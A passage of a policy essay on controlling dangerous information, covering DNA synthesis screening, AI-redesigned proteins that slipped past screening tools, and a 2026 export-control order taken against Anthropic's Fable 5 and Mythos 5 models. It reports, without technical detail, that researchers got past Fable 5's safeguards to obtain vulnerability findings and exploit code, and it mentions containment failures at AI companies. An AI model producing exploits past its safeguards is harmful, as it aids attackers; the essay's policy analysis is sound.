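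To build a screening list, experts have to go through the scientific literature and mark the sequences that cause harm. Each entry may come from a published paper, but an attacker with the finished list would need a good deal less reading and judgment. In the case over Morland's hydrogen bomb article, the government argued that public facts can become dangerous when combined. That argument seems stronger here, because experts would have chosen the entries for their danger.

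Suppliers can't easily judge whether a secret list is any good, and outside scientists can't correct its mistakes. Orders also need to be kept secret, because they may reveal a drug company's unpublished research. Blackwatch ran against a database at the supplier, so customers' sequences never had to be sent elsewhere. But giving every supplier a copy of a sensitive list would put hundreds of copies in circulation, and sending every order to one trusted screener would expose customers' research.

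SecureDNA, a Swiss nonprofit, uses cryptography to screen DNA orders without seeing them or showing suppliers its hazard list. The supplier's computer scrambles the order before sending it out. Several separate servers each apply their own part of a secret key, and another server compares the resulting codes with a hazard list scrambled the same way. If there is a match, the supplier gets a warning. A warning still reveals a little about the list, so SecureDNA has to control who may use the service.

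The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, has instead built an open-source screening tool called the Common Mechanism. A small company can use it without paying a vendor, but anyone can inspect how it works, including people who might want to evade screening. An open tool seems better suited to sequences already widely known to be dangerous, and a hidden list to hazards that few people have noticed.

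Information about the suppliers can be hazardous too. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) lists "strategic ambiguity" among the goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security. This means that public information should not make it easy to identify suppliers that might let a dangerous order through. The November 2026 policy conflicts with that goal because HHS will publish a list of compliant suppliers so that buyers can identify them. Absence from the list does not prove that a supplier fails to screen, but the conflict will shrink only as more suppliers qualify.

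### Managed access to a sensitive result

In October 2025 *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a Microsoft-led study by Bruce Wittmann, Tessa Alexanian and colleagues. They found that some screening tools failed to flag certain harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. Before publishing, they worked with the tools' makers to improve detection.

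The paper raised the same dilemma that the bird flu papers had posed in 2011. Developers of screening tools needed the data to test their products, but the same data could have helped someone trying to defeat those tools. The team published its general findings and put the sensitive data and some of the code under managed access, with an outside body, IBBIS, deciding who may see them. Researchers who want the material must give their name, affiliation and intended use. Reviewers assess each request, and successful applicants accept terms on using and sharing the files.

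Access is tiered, with stricter conditions for more sensitive material. The arrangement also provides for releasing material that stops being sensitive, and for another organization to take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft supplied money to keep the arrangement running. These details settle questions that officials left open in the bird flu case.

The conditions were also easier than for the flu papers. Wittmann and colleagues planned the arrangement before publication, its main users were a fairly small community of specialists, and no health ministry needed the files to watch for an outbreak. Managed access can't undo a leak, and a recipient willing to break the agreement can easily copy the files. It mainly reduces the number of people who could leak them and records who those people are. Even so, the arrangement shows that a journal can publish a sensitive result without full disclosure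 or government classification.

### US rules from 2010 to 2026

The United States issued the world's first national screening guidance in 2010, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. The government chose voluntary guidance because it could revise guidance as the science changed and would not need to set up a regulator. The NSABB had recommended in 2006 that federal funding depend on buying from compliant suppliers, but the government did not adopt the idea until 2024.

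| Year | Rule | What suppliers should screen | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | HHS guidance | Double-stranded DNA, for stretches of at least 200 nucleotide pairs unique to regulated agents | Nobody (voluntary) |
| 2023 | Revised HHS guidance | All synthetic DNA and RNA, in windows of 50 nucleotides, for anything that contributes to disease or toxicity | Nobody (voluntary) |
| 2024 | White House framework | Windows of 200 nucleotides for regulated agents, with a 50-nucleotide window and a wider definition planned for October 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding |
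| 2026 | National policy | Every order of 50 nucleotides or more | Recipients of federal life-science funding, in phases until October 2027 |

OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI and presented screening as a way to manage the risks of AI in biology. The framework formally regulated customers, by requiring federally funded laboratories to buy only from suppliers that followed its rules. Suppliers mostly certified their own compliance.

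The framework barely got started. President Trump withdrew Biden's AI order in January 2025, which left the framework's standing in doubt. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives April 26, 2025 as the planned start of the framework's first stage. Nine days later, Executive Order 14292, which also ended the 2024 policy on dual-use research, gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The replacement appeared on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late.

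The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening keeps the funding condition but adds outside checks. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, explains how the policy will operate. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, verify the screening tools and run mock attacks against tools and suppliers. A supplier qualifies for HHS's public list if it sends each order through a verified tool, checks its customers, reports flagged orders and keeps the records. The tools will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so reporting will no longer depend only on a company that wants to keep its customer.

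Violations carry much the same penalties as breaking the July research policy, including the loss of federal funding. One researcher who buys from the wrong supplier can expose a whole university to these penalties, so universities have a strong reason to control purchasing centrally.

NIST may not be able to do all this, because its duties are subject to available funding and, as the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy pointed out, it has a great deal to do in a short time. Endy still considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese science newspaper article that relayed coverage from *Science*. Laboratories have no certified suppliers to choose from until NIST has tested the tools and HHS has published its list.

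### Proposals to cover the whole market

The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, who by one estimate carry out about 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States. It asks agencies to implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability" to all orders, but has no way to enforce this. A supplier that sells to both covered and privately funded buyers may well screen everyone, since running two systems is awkward, but one that sells only to privately funded buyers has little reason to pay for screening.

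Only Congress can easily change that. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act, introduced in 2023, was the first bill to propose mandatory standards, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). On January 29, 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. It would place its central duty on suppliers, whoever their customers are, and has its own enforcement mechanism, so the government would no longer have to work through a university's grants to influence a company that sells DNA.

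The House also has a bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197, and NTI wants the House and Senate to combine their bills early in the next Congress. In the version NTI prefers, every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of synthesis machines would have to screen. The Commerce Department would write binding rules within a year and review them every two years, and NIST would test the screening tools, including against sequences designed by AI. NTI reports that major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole US market. Such support is unusual for an industry facing regulation, but these companies already pay for screening and would like their competitors to pay too. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large firms could shape the rules to suit themselves and burden small ones.

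Leaders of AI companies have also called on Congress to make both screening and record-keeping mandatory, in an open letter published on June 3, 2026. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), one of the letter's two organizers, lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories, along with Nobel laureates, former security officials and leaders of DNA manufacturers.

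The letter, which GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) printed in full, notes that AI systems now outperform expert virologists on questions about laboratory procedures, but calls the evidence about present threats "genuinely mixed". It argues that the lack of knowledge that has held attackers back may erode, so the physical step of obtaining DNA deserves more protection. The signatories also think that customers who know their orders are traceable will be less inclined to misuse them. The proposed duties would fall on DNA manufacturers rather than on the AI executives who signed, so the manufacturers' support is better evidence that the proposal is practical.

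### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Commission's draft Biotech Act of December 16, 2025 would go further than current US policy by requiring every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the European Union to screen orders, whoever the customer is. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk, and fines could reach 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027, so the American funding rules and the European law could come into force at about the same time.

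The United Kingdom published voluntary guidance for suppliers and customers in October 2024. It covers mostly the same topics as the American guidance of 2023, which is also voluntary. New Zealand has a bill that would make screening mandatory, but it has stalled because of unrelated disputes about genetically modified organisms.

China has no national screening policy, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the international consortium and attest that they follow its protocol. They have a commercial reason to do so, since buyers in the United States account for perhaps 30% to 40% of worldwide purchases, and any foreign supplier that wants to sell to federally funded laboratories must meet American requirements. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that binding US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. Controls on nuclear information never had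 quite this kind of commercial incentive behind them, because countries seeking a bomb were not trying to sell to American customers.

### How much of the market screening covers

The international consortium has long estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world's capacity to make gene-length DNA. But *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Both figures can be right because a few big companies make most of the long sequences. Some of the other suppliers may also screen without advertising it. Zakaria and colleagues attribute much of the gap in screening to governments that have not yet considered the issue, rather than to companies that oppose screening.

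The second figure probably matters more for security. High coverage by volume means most customers face a check, but someone determined to avoid one needs only one supplier that doesn't check. Sentinel Bio therefore sets its 2030 target as a share of companies. It wants more than 80% to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognize sequences of concern in realistic tests.

The tools have improved. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four of them after their makers had updated them to cope with AI-redesigned proteins. Two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, and upgrades improved the other two. Horvitz, who also worked on the *Science* paper, still considers it urgent to develop methods that depend less on resemblance to known sequences. Such results apply only to suppliers that install the updated tools and follow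 up their warnings.

Shorter sequences remain a weak point. The new policy sets its threshold at 50 nucleotides. The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt otherwise welcomed the policy, but thought this limit and some vague wording left room for evasion. A lower threshold would produce more false alarms, because shorter sequences are more likely to match something by chance, and an expert has to spend time on each alarm. Monrad and colleagues now think that checking gene-length orders is not enough. They want to develop screening for shorter pieces, and say they would give screening as a whole a lower priority if technical change made it much less reliable.

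Benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in a customer's laboratory, could remove the supplier from the process. The 2024 framework covered their sale and asked manufacturers to build in screening. The 2026 policy requires new machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorized, but allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Moving the control from the supplier to the machine is sensible, but it depends on the machine being hard to tamper with. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the requirement applies only to new machines. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange older ones. She added that scientists can modify DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch, so she wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness as well.

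Monrad and colleagues consider secure benchtop machines necessary to meet their 2030 goals. As far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing the machines.

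## The June 2026 export-control order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used US export law to restrict who could use two of Anthropic's models, and the restriction applied to the company's own foreign employees. Export law can control information itself, even when it is shared within a single building. DNA screening controls the sale of a molecule but doesn't restrict the circulation of its sequence.

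### Deemed exports

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Both blueprints and spoken explanations can count as technology.

Suppose a Brazilian engineer on a work visa joins an Ohio laboratory that designs a controlled machine. If a colleague shows her the drawings, US law treats this as an export to Brazil, even if they never leave the room. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the rule, under which this is a "deemed export" to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If the laboratory would need a license to mail the drawings to Brazil, it normally needs one to show them to her. Once she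 becomes a US permanent resident, she no longer counts as foreign under the rule, and her colleagues can show her the drawings without an export license.

A deemed export can happen whether or not the laboratory ever sells the machine. It can happen on the first day of a project, long before the kind of release that triggers most duties in AI law.

BIS usually extends its controls by publishing rules, but it can also require a single company to get a license for a particular kind of export by sending it an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the government does not publish these letters and has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that slows down a rule.

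### From release to shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company considered it too dangerous to release publicly and gave it only to the US government and a few dozen security vendors and technology companies, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release.

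A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations doing defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the problem to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent but said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

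On the morning of Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic didn't, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license before Anthropic could export either model, transfer it within a country, or release it to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including foreign employees at its U.S. offices.

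American citizens and permanent residents could still legally use the models. But Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would have to disable the models for all customers, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality on such short notice. By about 10 p.m. the public had lost access to Fable 5.

### The partial exemption and the withdrawal

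Two weeks of daily talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to organizations on an approved list and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 US institutions, among them companies and government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* noted that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

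The exemption did not mention Fable 5. Read literally, it let a Canadian engineer at Anthropic use the version with fewer safeguards but still required her to have a license for Fable 5, the safer version. The exemption probably omitted Fable 5 because the talks had not yet settled its public release, not because of any view about which version was riskier for staff to use.

On June 30 the department withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, under the conditions in Lutnick's letter, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

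According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to assign staff and computing power to joint research.

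### Was the order justified?

David Sacks, a presidential adviser, defended the order the next day. Sacks said that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the administration had acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Other White House officials called the controls a last resort, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). In Axios's *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), one official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defenses.

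Anthropic answered that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. Amazon's technique had led Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested weaker models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

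Anthropic stood to benefit from these results, but the government has published no evidence against them. If they are right, the technique did not give anyone access to the abilities that made Mythos dangerous. Officials still had some reason to worry on June 12. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and the public version was the same model behind safeguards that the company admitted were imperfect. If officials suspected those safeguards had failed, they could reasonably want the model offline while they checked. But that would justify a pause of a few days for every user more easily than a control based on nationality.

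Another argument for the order concerned China. Semafor reported US concern that Anthropic had released Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. Export law suits that problem better than it suits a faulty safeguard, which an American criminal could also exploit.

An essay in Lawfare says export controls on such a model could be justified but calls the earlier controls on chips a cautionary tale. Chinese companies narrowed the gap with American ones despite three years of restrictions, and the essay suggests the restrictions may even have encouraged them.

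### Staff access and research

Axios reported that Anthropic felt the effects immediately because many of its foreign-born workers needed the models. There seems to be no public count of the workers who lost access, and no account of which projects stopped or slowed.

"Foreign-born" also overstates the number of employees affected. Rumors spread that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had just joined Anthropic, could not use the company's model. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* repeated the claim in its headline but said in the text that he has a green card, so the order did not apply to him. Anthropic declined to confirm details about individual employees. Those who lost access could still use Anthropic's earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.8, so they could presumably continue much of their work with a weaker tool.

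The effect on safety work may have been more serious. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on the weights could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Anthropic built its new classifier within eighteen days, but nobody outside the company can tell how much faster the whole team would have built it. Rozenshtein also expected such controls to make it very difficult, over time, for American AI companies to recruit from abroad.

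Companies that used Anthropic's models faced a similar problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to find out which foreign employees could reach the models, including indirectly. For example, an internal program might send a foreign employee's request to Fable 5 without anyone choosing the model. Such access is harder to trace than a person opening a drawing, and would be harder still to trace inside an AI company, where automated systems do much of the work.

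The order may also have changed what Anthropic knows about its customers. HSF Kramer noticed that the company had updated its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship and nationality information, presumably to comply with the order.

### The legal grounds and the objections

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The first is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

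The first objection is that nobody had treated an AI model as controlled technology before, although software has long been subject to export controls and BIS still controls some encryption tools. The law defines technology as information needed for some other item, such as a machine or a program. The letter did not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was needed.

Rozenshtein suggested that a model's *outputs* might qualify if they contained information needed for a controlled item, such as equipment or software for cyberattacks. *Harvard Law Review* doubted that this could justify the order, because Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs. Most of what Fable 5 produces has nothing to do with cyberattacks, so the theory would support an output filter more easily than a ban on all foreign use.

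The next objection is that remote access to a model is not an export. A Fable 5 user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, but never receives the weights. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on a provider's servers is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use. Mayer Brown points out that Congress would have little need for that bill if BIS already had the power.

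The government could reply that repeated access amounts to a slow transfer, because a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this, which is called distillation. *Harvard Law Review* rejects the argument by comparing repeated access to machine-readable object code, which the regulations exclude from deemed exports even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. This seems persuasive as a reading of the current rules, though distillation may be a good reason for Congress to change them.

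The order may have had its strongest legal basis when applied to Anthropic staff who build and modify the model by working directly on its weights. Rozenshtein considers weights the best fit for export law, and according to *Harvard Law Review*, giving a foreign employee access to them probably counts as a release. An employee who only used Fable 5 as an assistant was legally much closer to a customer.

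Critics also objected to the scope and procedure of Lutnick's letter. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied the license requirement to all foreigners, including Canadians and Britons. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked whether the department had followed the statute's process of interagency review and public notice for emerging technologies, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

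The letter was secret until Bloomberg published it on June 16. An official told Axios that other models did not reach Mythos's level, which would be a sensible reason to act against only one company. But the flaw that prompted the order involved tasks that other models could do. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court, after the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk for refusing to drop limits on military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection between the order and this dispute, but outsiders couldn't check his claim without a published standard for such orders.

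### The 2025 rule on model weights

The government once had a public rule on the subject. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips country by country and added model weights to the list of controlled items. The rule did not control remote use of a model.

The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, saying that it "would have stifled American innovation". *Harvard Law Review* calls this a rescission, while Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing the rule. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reported that the administration had promised a replacement without specifying its form. As a result, when the department wanted to control an AI model a year later, it had no published category to put the model in.

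Keeping the 2025 rule would not have given the department what it wanted in June 2026, because the weights of Fable 5 stayed on servers Anthropic controlled and the department was worried about what outside users could do. For internal use, though, the 2025 approach was arguably better, because it applied to the weights themselves, which a thief could steal or an employee could copy, and because companies could read the rule in advance.

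### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Anthropic did not sue over the order, but its customer Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, filed a complaint in federal court in Washington on June 23. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion said that Fable 5 was integral to its platform, that it had a contractual right to use the model, and that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion asked the court to cancel the order.

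Legion dropped the case after Anthropic's models became available again. In *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, quotes one of its lawyers as saying that any company building on American AI still faces the same threat. No judge ruled on whether a model is technology or whether using it is an export, so the main question stayed open, as it did in the *Progressive*, Bernstein and Fouchier cases.

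The department does not appear to have issued a general export rule on AI models since then. Mayer Brown suggested that the department could put dangerous models in a temporary category for newly controlled items, with published technical criteria. Other developers could then at least use the criteria to predict when they would receive a letter.

### De facto licensing

President Trump stated in Executive Order 14409 that nothing in its section on frontier models authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later, his Commerce Department forced two models offline. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argued that this was the kind of mandatory approval the president had ruled out.

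On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI had planned to make the model available to everyone. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

Adam Conner's August article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a law. OpenAI agreed to the delay, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that refused. Conner worries that a president could approve a friendly company's model and hold back a rival's, or give one political party early access, without the public finding out. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that Congress may need to give presidents a temporary power to restrict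 a model, but he wants that power to come with public disclosure and access to the courts.

The administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), in *Lawfare*, noted that outsiders still didn't know, among other things, which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether companies under it may share their models with foreign governments. In June, the law firm Paul, Weiss had expected that the benchmarks for deciding which models to cover might be classified. A developer without access to those benchmarks could not be sure whether its own model was covered.

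"Licensing" seems a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, especially since one official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. But a formal licensing system would be easier to challenge. Just Security had predicted in June that the courts would immediately stop any permit system without a plausible basis in statute. Commerce did have a statute it could cite, and the only known lawsuit ended before a judge could decide whether that statute was enough. The June letter lacked the clear standards, deadlines and right of appeal that Mark and Scher wanted in a licensing system.

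Anthropic and its critics in government agree that the government should be able to block dangerous releases. Days before the order, Amodei had called for such a power, based on outside assessment and protected against political favoritism. On June 12, the company repeated that it supported the power but wanted a transparent process based on technical facts.

### Speed, nationality and safety

Anthropic cut off public access to the models less than five hours after the letter arrived. It could switch them off centrally and chose to obey, so officials did not have to recall copies or inspect anything. Officials also had a legal tool that could apply to employees. The exemption of June 26 dealt with staff access separately from public release, a distinction that much of AI law still lacks.

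Ordering a shutdown was easier than regulating how people used the models. The department decided who could use them by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether a particular person is dangerous. An American employee planning to misuse Mythos 5 could still legally use it, while a British colleague trying to make it safer could not. Nuclear secrecy law at least requires a background investigation of each person before they get access. Nationality could be relevant if the danger was pressure from a foreign intelligence service, but then a control limited to a few countries would have made more sense.

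The order also placed no safety conditions on use by Americans. It did not require Anthropic to test Mythos 5 before its American staff used it to help build the next model, or to monitor or report on that work. Because an AI agent is not a foreign person, one that an American had set to work inside the company could have acted unsupervised without raising an export-control issue. California's law works much more slowly, but it requires large developers to manage the risks of using their models internally.

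The June 30 conditions were closer to safety rules, since they covered future models and required Anthropic to look for security risks. Neither side has published the protocols that will determine how far the conditions apply to internal use. The testing Anthropic promised takes place before a "broad release", by which time its own staff may have been using the model for months.

Controlling only the release of a powerful model could lengthen the period in which only its developer has it. OpenAI waited twelve days for permission to launch GPT-5.6 broadly, and no public account of the arrangement mentions any limit on OpenAI's own use of the model during the wait.

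## Are AI models harder to contain than other dangerous information?

Export control is the only one of the four US regimes in the table below that has so far restricted a frontier model. The other three cover nuclear secrets, biology experiments and DNA orders, and for the last two the table describes the rules issued in 2026.

| | Nuclear classification | Dual-use research review | DNA screening | Export control |
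|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Information about nuclear weapons and the material for them | Experiments that could make a biological agent more dangerous | Orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | Transfer of controlled goods, software and technology abroad or to foreign nationals |
| When the duty starts | When the information comes into existence | Before a scientist applies for federal money | When a customer places an order | Before the transfer |
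| Whom it binds | Anyone who has the information, though courts have not settled its reach over private inventors | Federally funded scientists and their institutions | Federally funded buyers and, through them, suppliers | Exporters, or a single company that receives a letter |
| Who checks | Department of Energy | The institution, then one federal review body | The supplier, with tools that NIST verifies | Commerce Department |
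| Penalty | Fines, prison, court orders | Loss of federal funding | Loss of federal funding | Fines, prison, loss of export rights |
| Record | Delayed some bomb programs but did not stop Soviet spies | Few reviews under the old rules; too early to judge the new ones | Covers most production, but few suppliers visibly screen | Took two models offline in hours; did not stop encryption from spreading |

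### A model that staff want to use tomorrow

Suppose a company finishes training a model on Monday and finds in testing that the model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Several hundred employees, some of them foreign nationals, want to start using it for research on Tuesday.

Under the four regimes as they stand, the company would probably have no obligations to the government before then. As far as anyone knows, the model contains no nuclear secrets. The company takes no federal research money, and nobody has ordered any DNA. The Commerce Department has no published category for AI models and has not sent the company a letter. A more useful question is what obligations the company would have if Congress copied each regime's trigger into a law on AI.

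Under an AI law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, the model would have been secret from the moment training produced it, before anyone tested it. The company could legally make and keep it, but each employee would need a background investigation and a work-related reason for access. Tschirhart and Stockton (2025), in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, report that a standard government check can take months or even years. Almost nobody could start working with the model right away, and the engineers who had already tested it might count as unauthorized recipients.

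A rule copied from the research policy would have applied even earlier, because that policy requires scientists to assess the danger before they apply for funding. The company would have had to predict, before training, what the model might be able to do. If it had wrongly predicted no danger, then after Monday's results it would have to stop work immediately and notify the authorities within 24 hours. It could not put a model in the prohibited category into use. A borderline model would have to wait for an outside review, which should take no more than 90 days.

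Of the three precedents, DNA screening applies latest, at the point of sale. Suppliers check what they sell, so under the same approach a company that kept its AI model from customers would have no obligations. The rule for new benchtop synthesizers is closer to covering internal use, because it requires a machine in the customer's own laboratory to block any job that a verified screener has not authorized. Under a similar rule for AI, the company would have to confirm each user's identity, run every request through a tested filter and keep the records for years. If it already had the filter, its staff could start using the model almost immediately.

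If the Commerce Department put an AI model on a control list, employees who are American citizens or permanent residents could use it immediately, while most of their other colleagues would have to wait for an export license.

California's existing law would require the company to follow its own published framework, including any review it promises before using a model "extensively internally". The company would also have to cover the risk in its next summary to the state, which might not be due for three months.

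### Duties that start before release

Kwon and Casper are right that most duties in AI law begin when a company sells or releases a model. But legislators chose that starting point, and the older regimes show that they could choose an earlier one. Nuclear secrecy begins when the information exists, and research review begins before the experiment does. A deemed export can take place inside an office, without a product.

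A duty that applies before release does little good if nobody finds out when a company ignores it. Two earlier rules of this kind had that weakness. Officials could not easily find inventors who ignored the Atomic Energy Act's reporting duty, and outsiders could not tell how many risky pathogen projects never reached the 2017 review panel.

AI companies are at least as opaque to outsiders. After the containment failures of 2026, KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed such failures. No rule in force required companies to disclose them publicly, although California requires hacked companies to reveal data breaches. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have had no containment failures or may have kept them private. The confidential reports that California requires would fill part of this gap, but only for incidents that meet the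 law's definitions.

The late start of legal duties on AI is therefore a weak reason to think that governments can't regulate internal use. A better reason is that it is hard to know what happens inside a company, and it would still be hard if the duties began on the day training ended.

### Private makers

Private ownership evidently doesn't prevent regulation, although critics doubt that early nuclear secrecy, which operated inside a government project, has much to offer an industry of private companies. The government has since extended that secrecy to private firms, first through contracts and permits and later by classifying SILEX, a technology that a company had invented. The suppliers that screen DNA are private too, and Anthropic shut off two models within five hours of receiving a letter.

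It is less clear that a private owner can keep a secret from a foreign intelligence service. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) defined five levels of security for AI companies, based partly on interviews with 32 experts. The first level stops amateurs. The third should stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, and the fifth should stop most of the highest-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged the fifth level "currently not possible" and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

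Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have since drafted rules for the fifth level, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion to spend over several years. Much of the draft comes from government practice, including building standards for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Background checks are harder to copy, because a private employer lacks the government's powers and information. The draft uses five tiers of private vetting instead, but Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether this will be enough.

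A company that vetted strictly would also lose some of the people it most wants. Tschirhart and Stockton cite an estimate that nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, and they doubt that investigators could clear a large fraction of them. Competition for staff adds to the problem. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told Tschirhart and Stockton that engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would leave for a startup. The wartime government could isolate its physicists at Los Alamos partly because few other employers were competing for them.

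Private ownership is thus a poor argument against rules. A company that tightens its security pays the full cost, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people, so private ownership is a fairly good reason not to rely on each company to decide how much to spend on security.

### Copying

AI models are easy to copy, as was much of the dangerous information that came before them. The poliovirus genome is about 7,500 letters long and would fit in an email. Bernstein's encryption program fit on a few printed pages, and Soviet spies obtained the American bomb design without computers.

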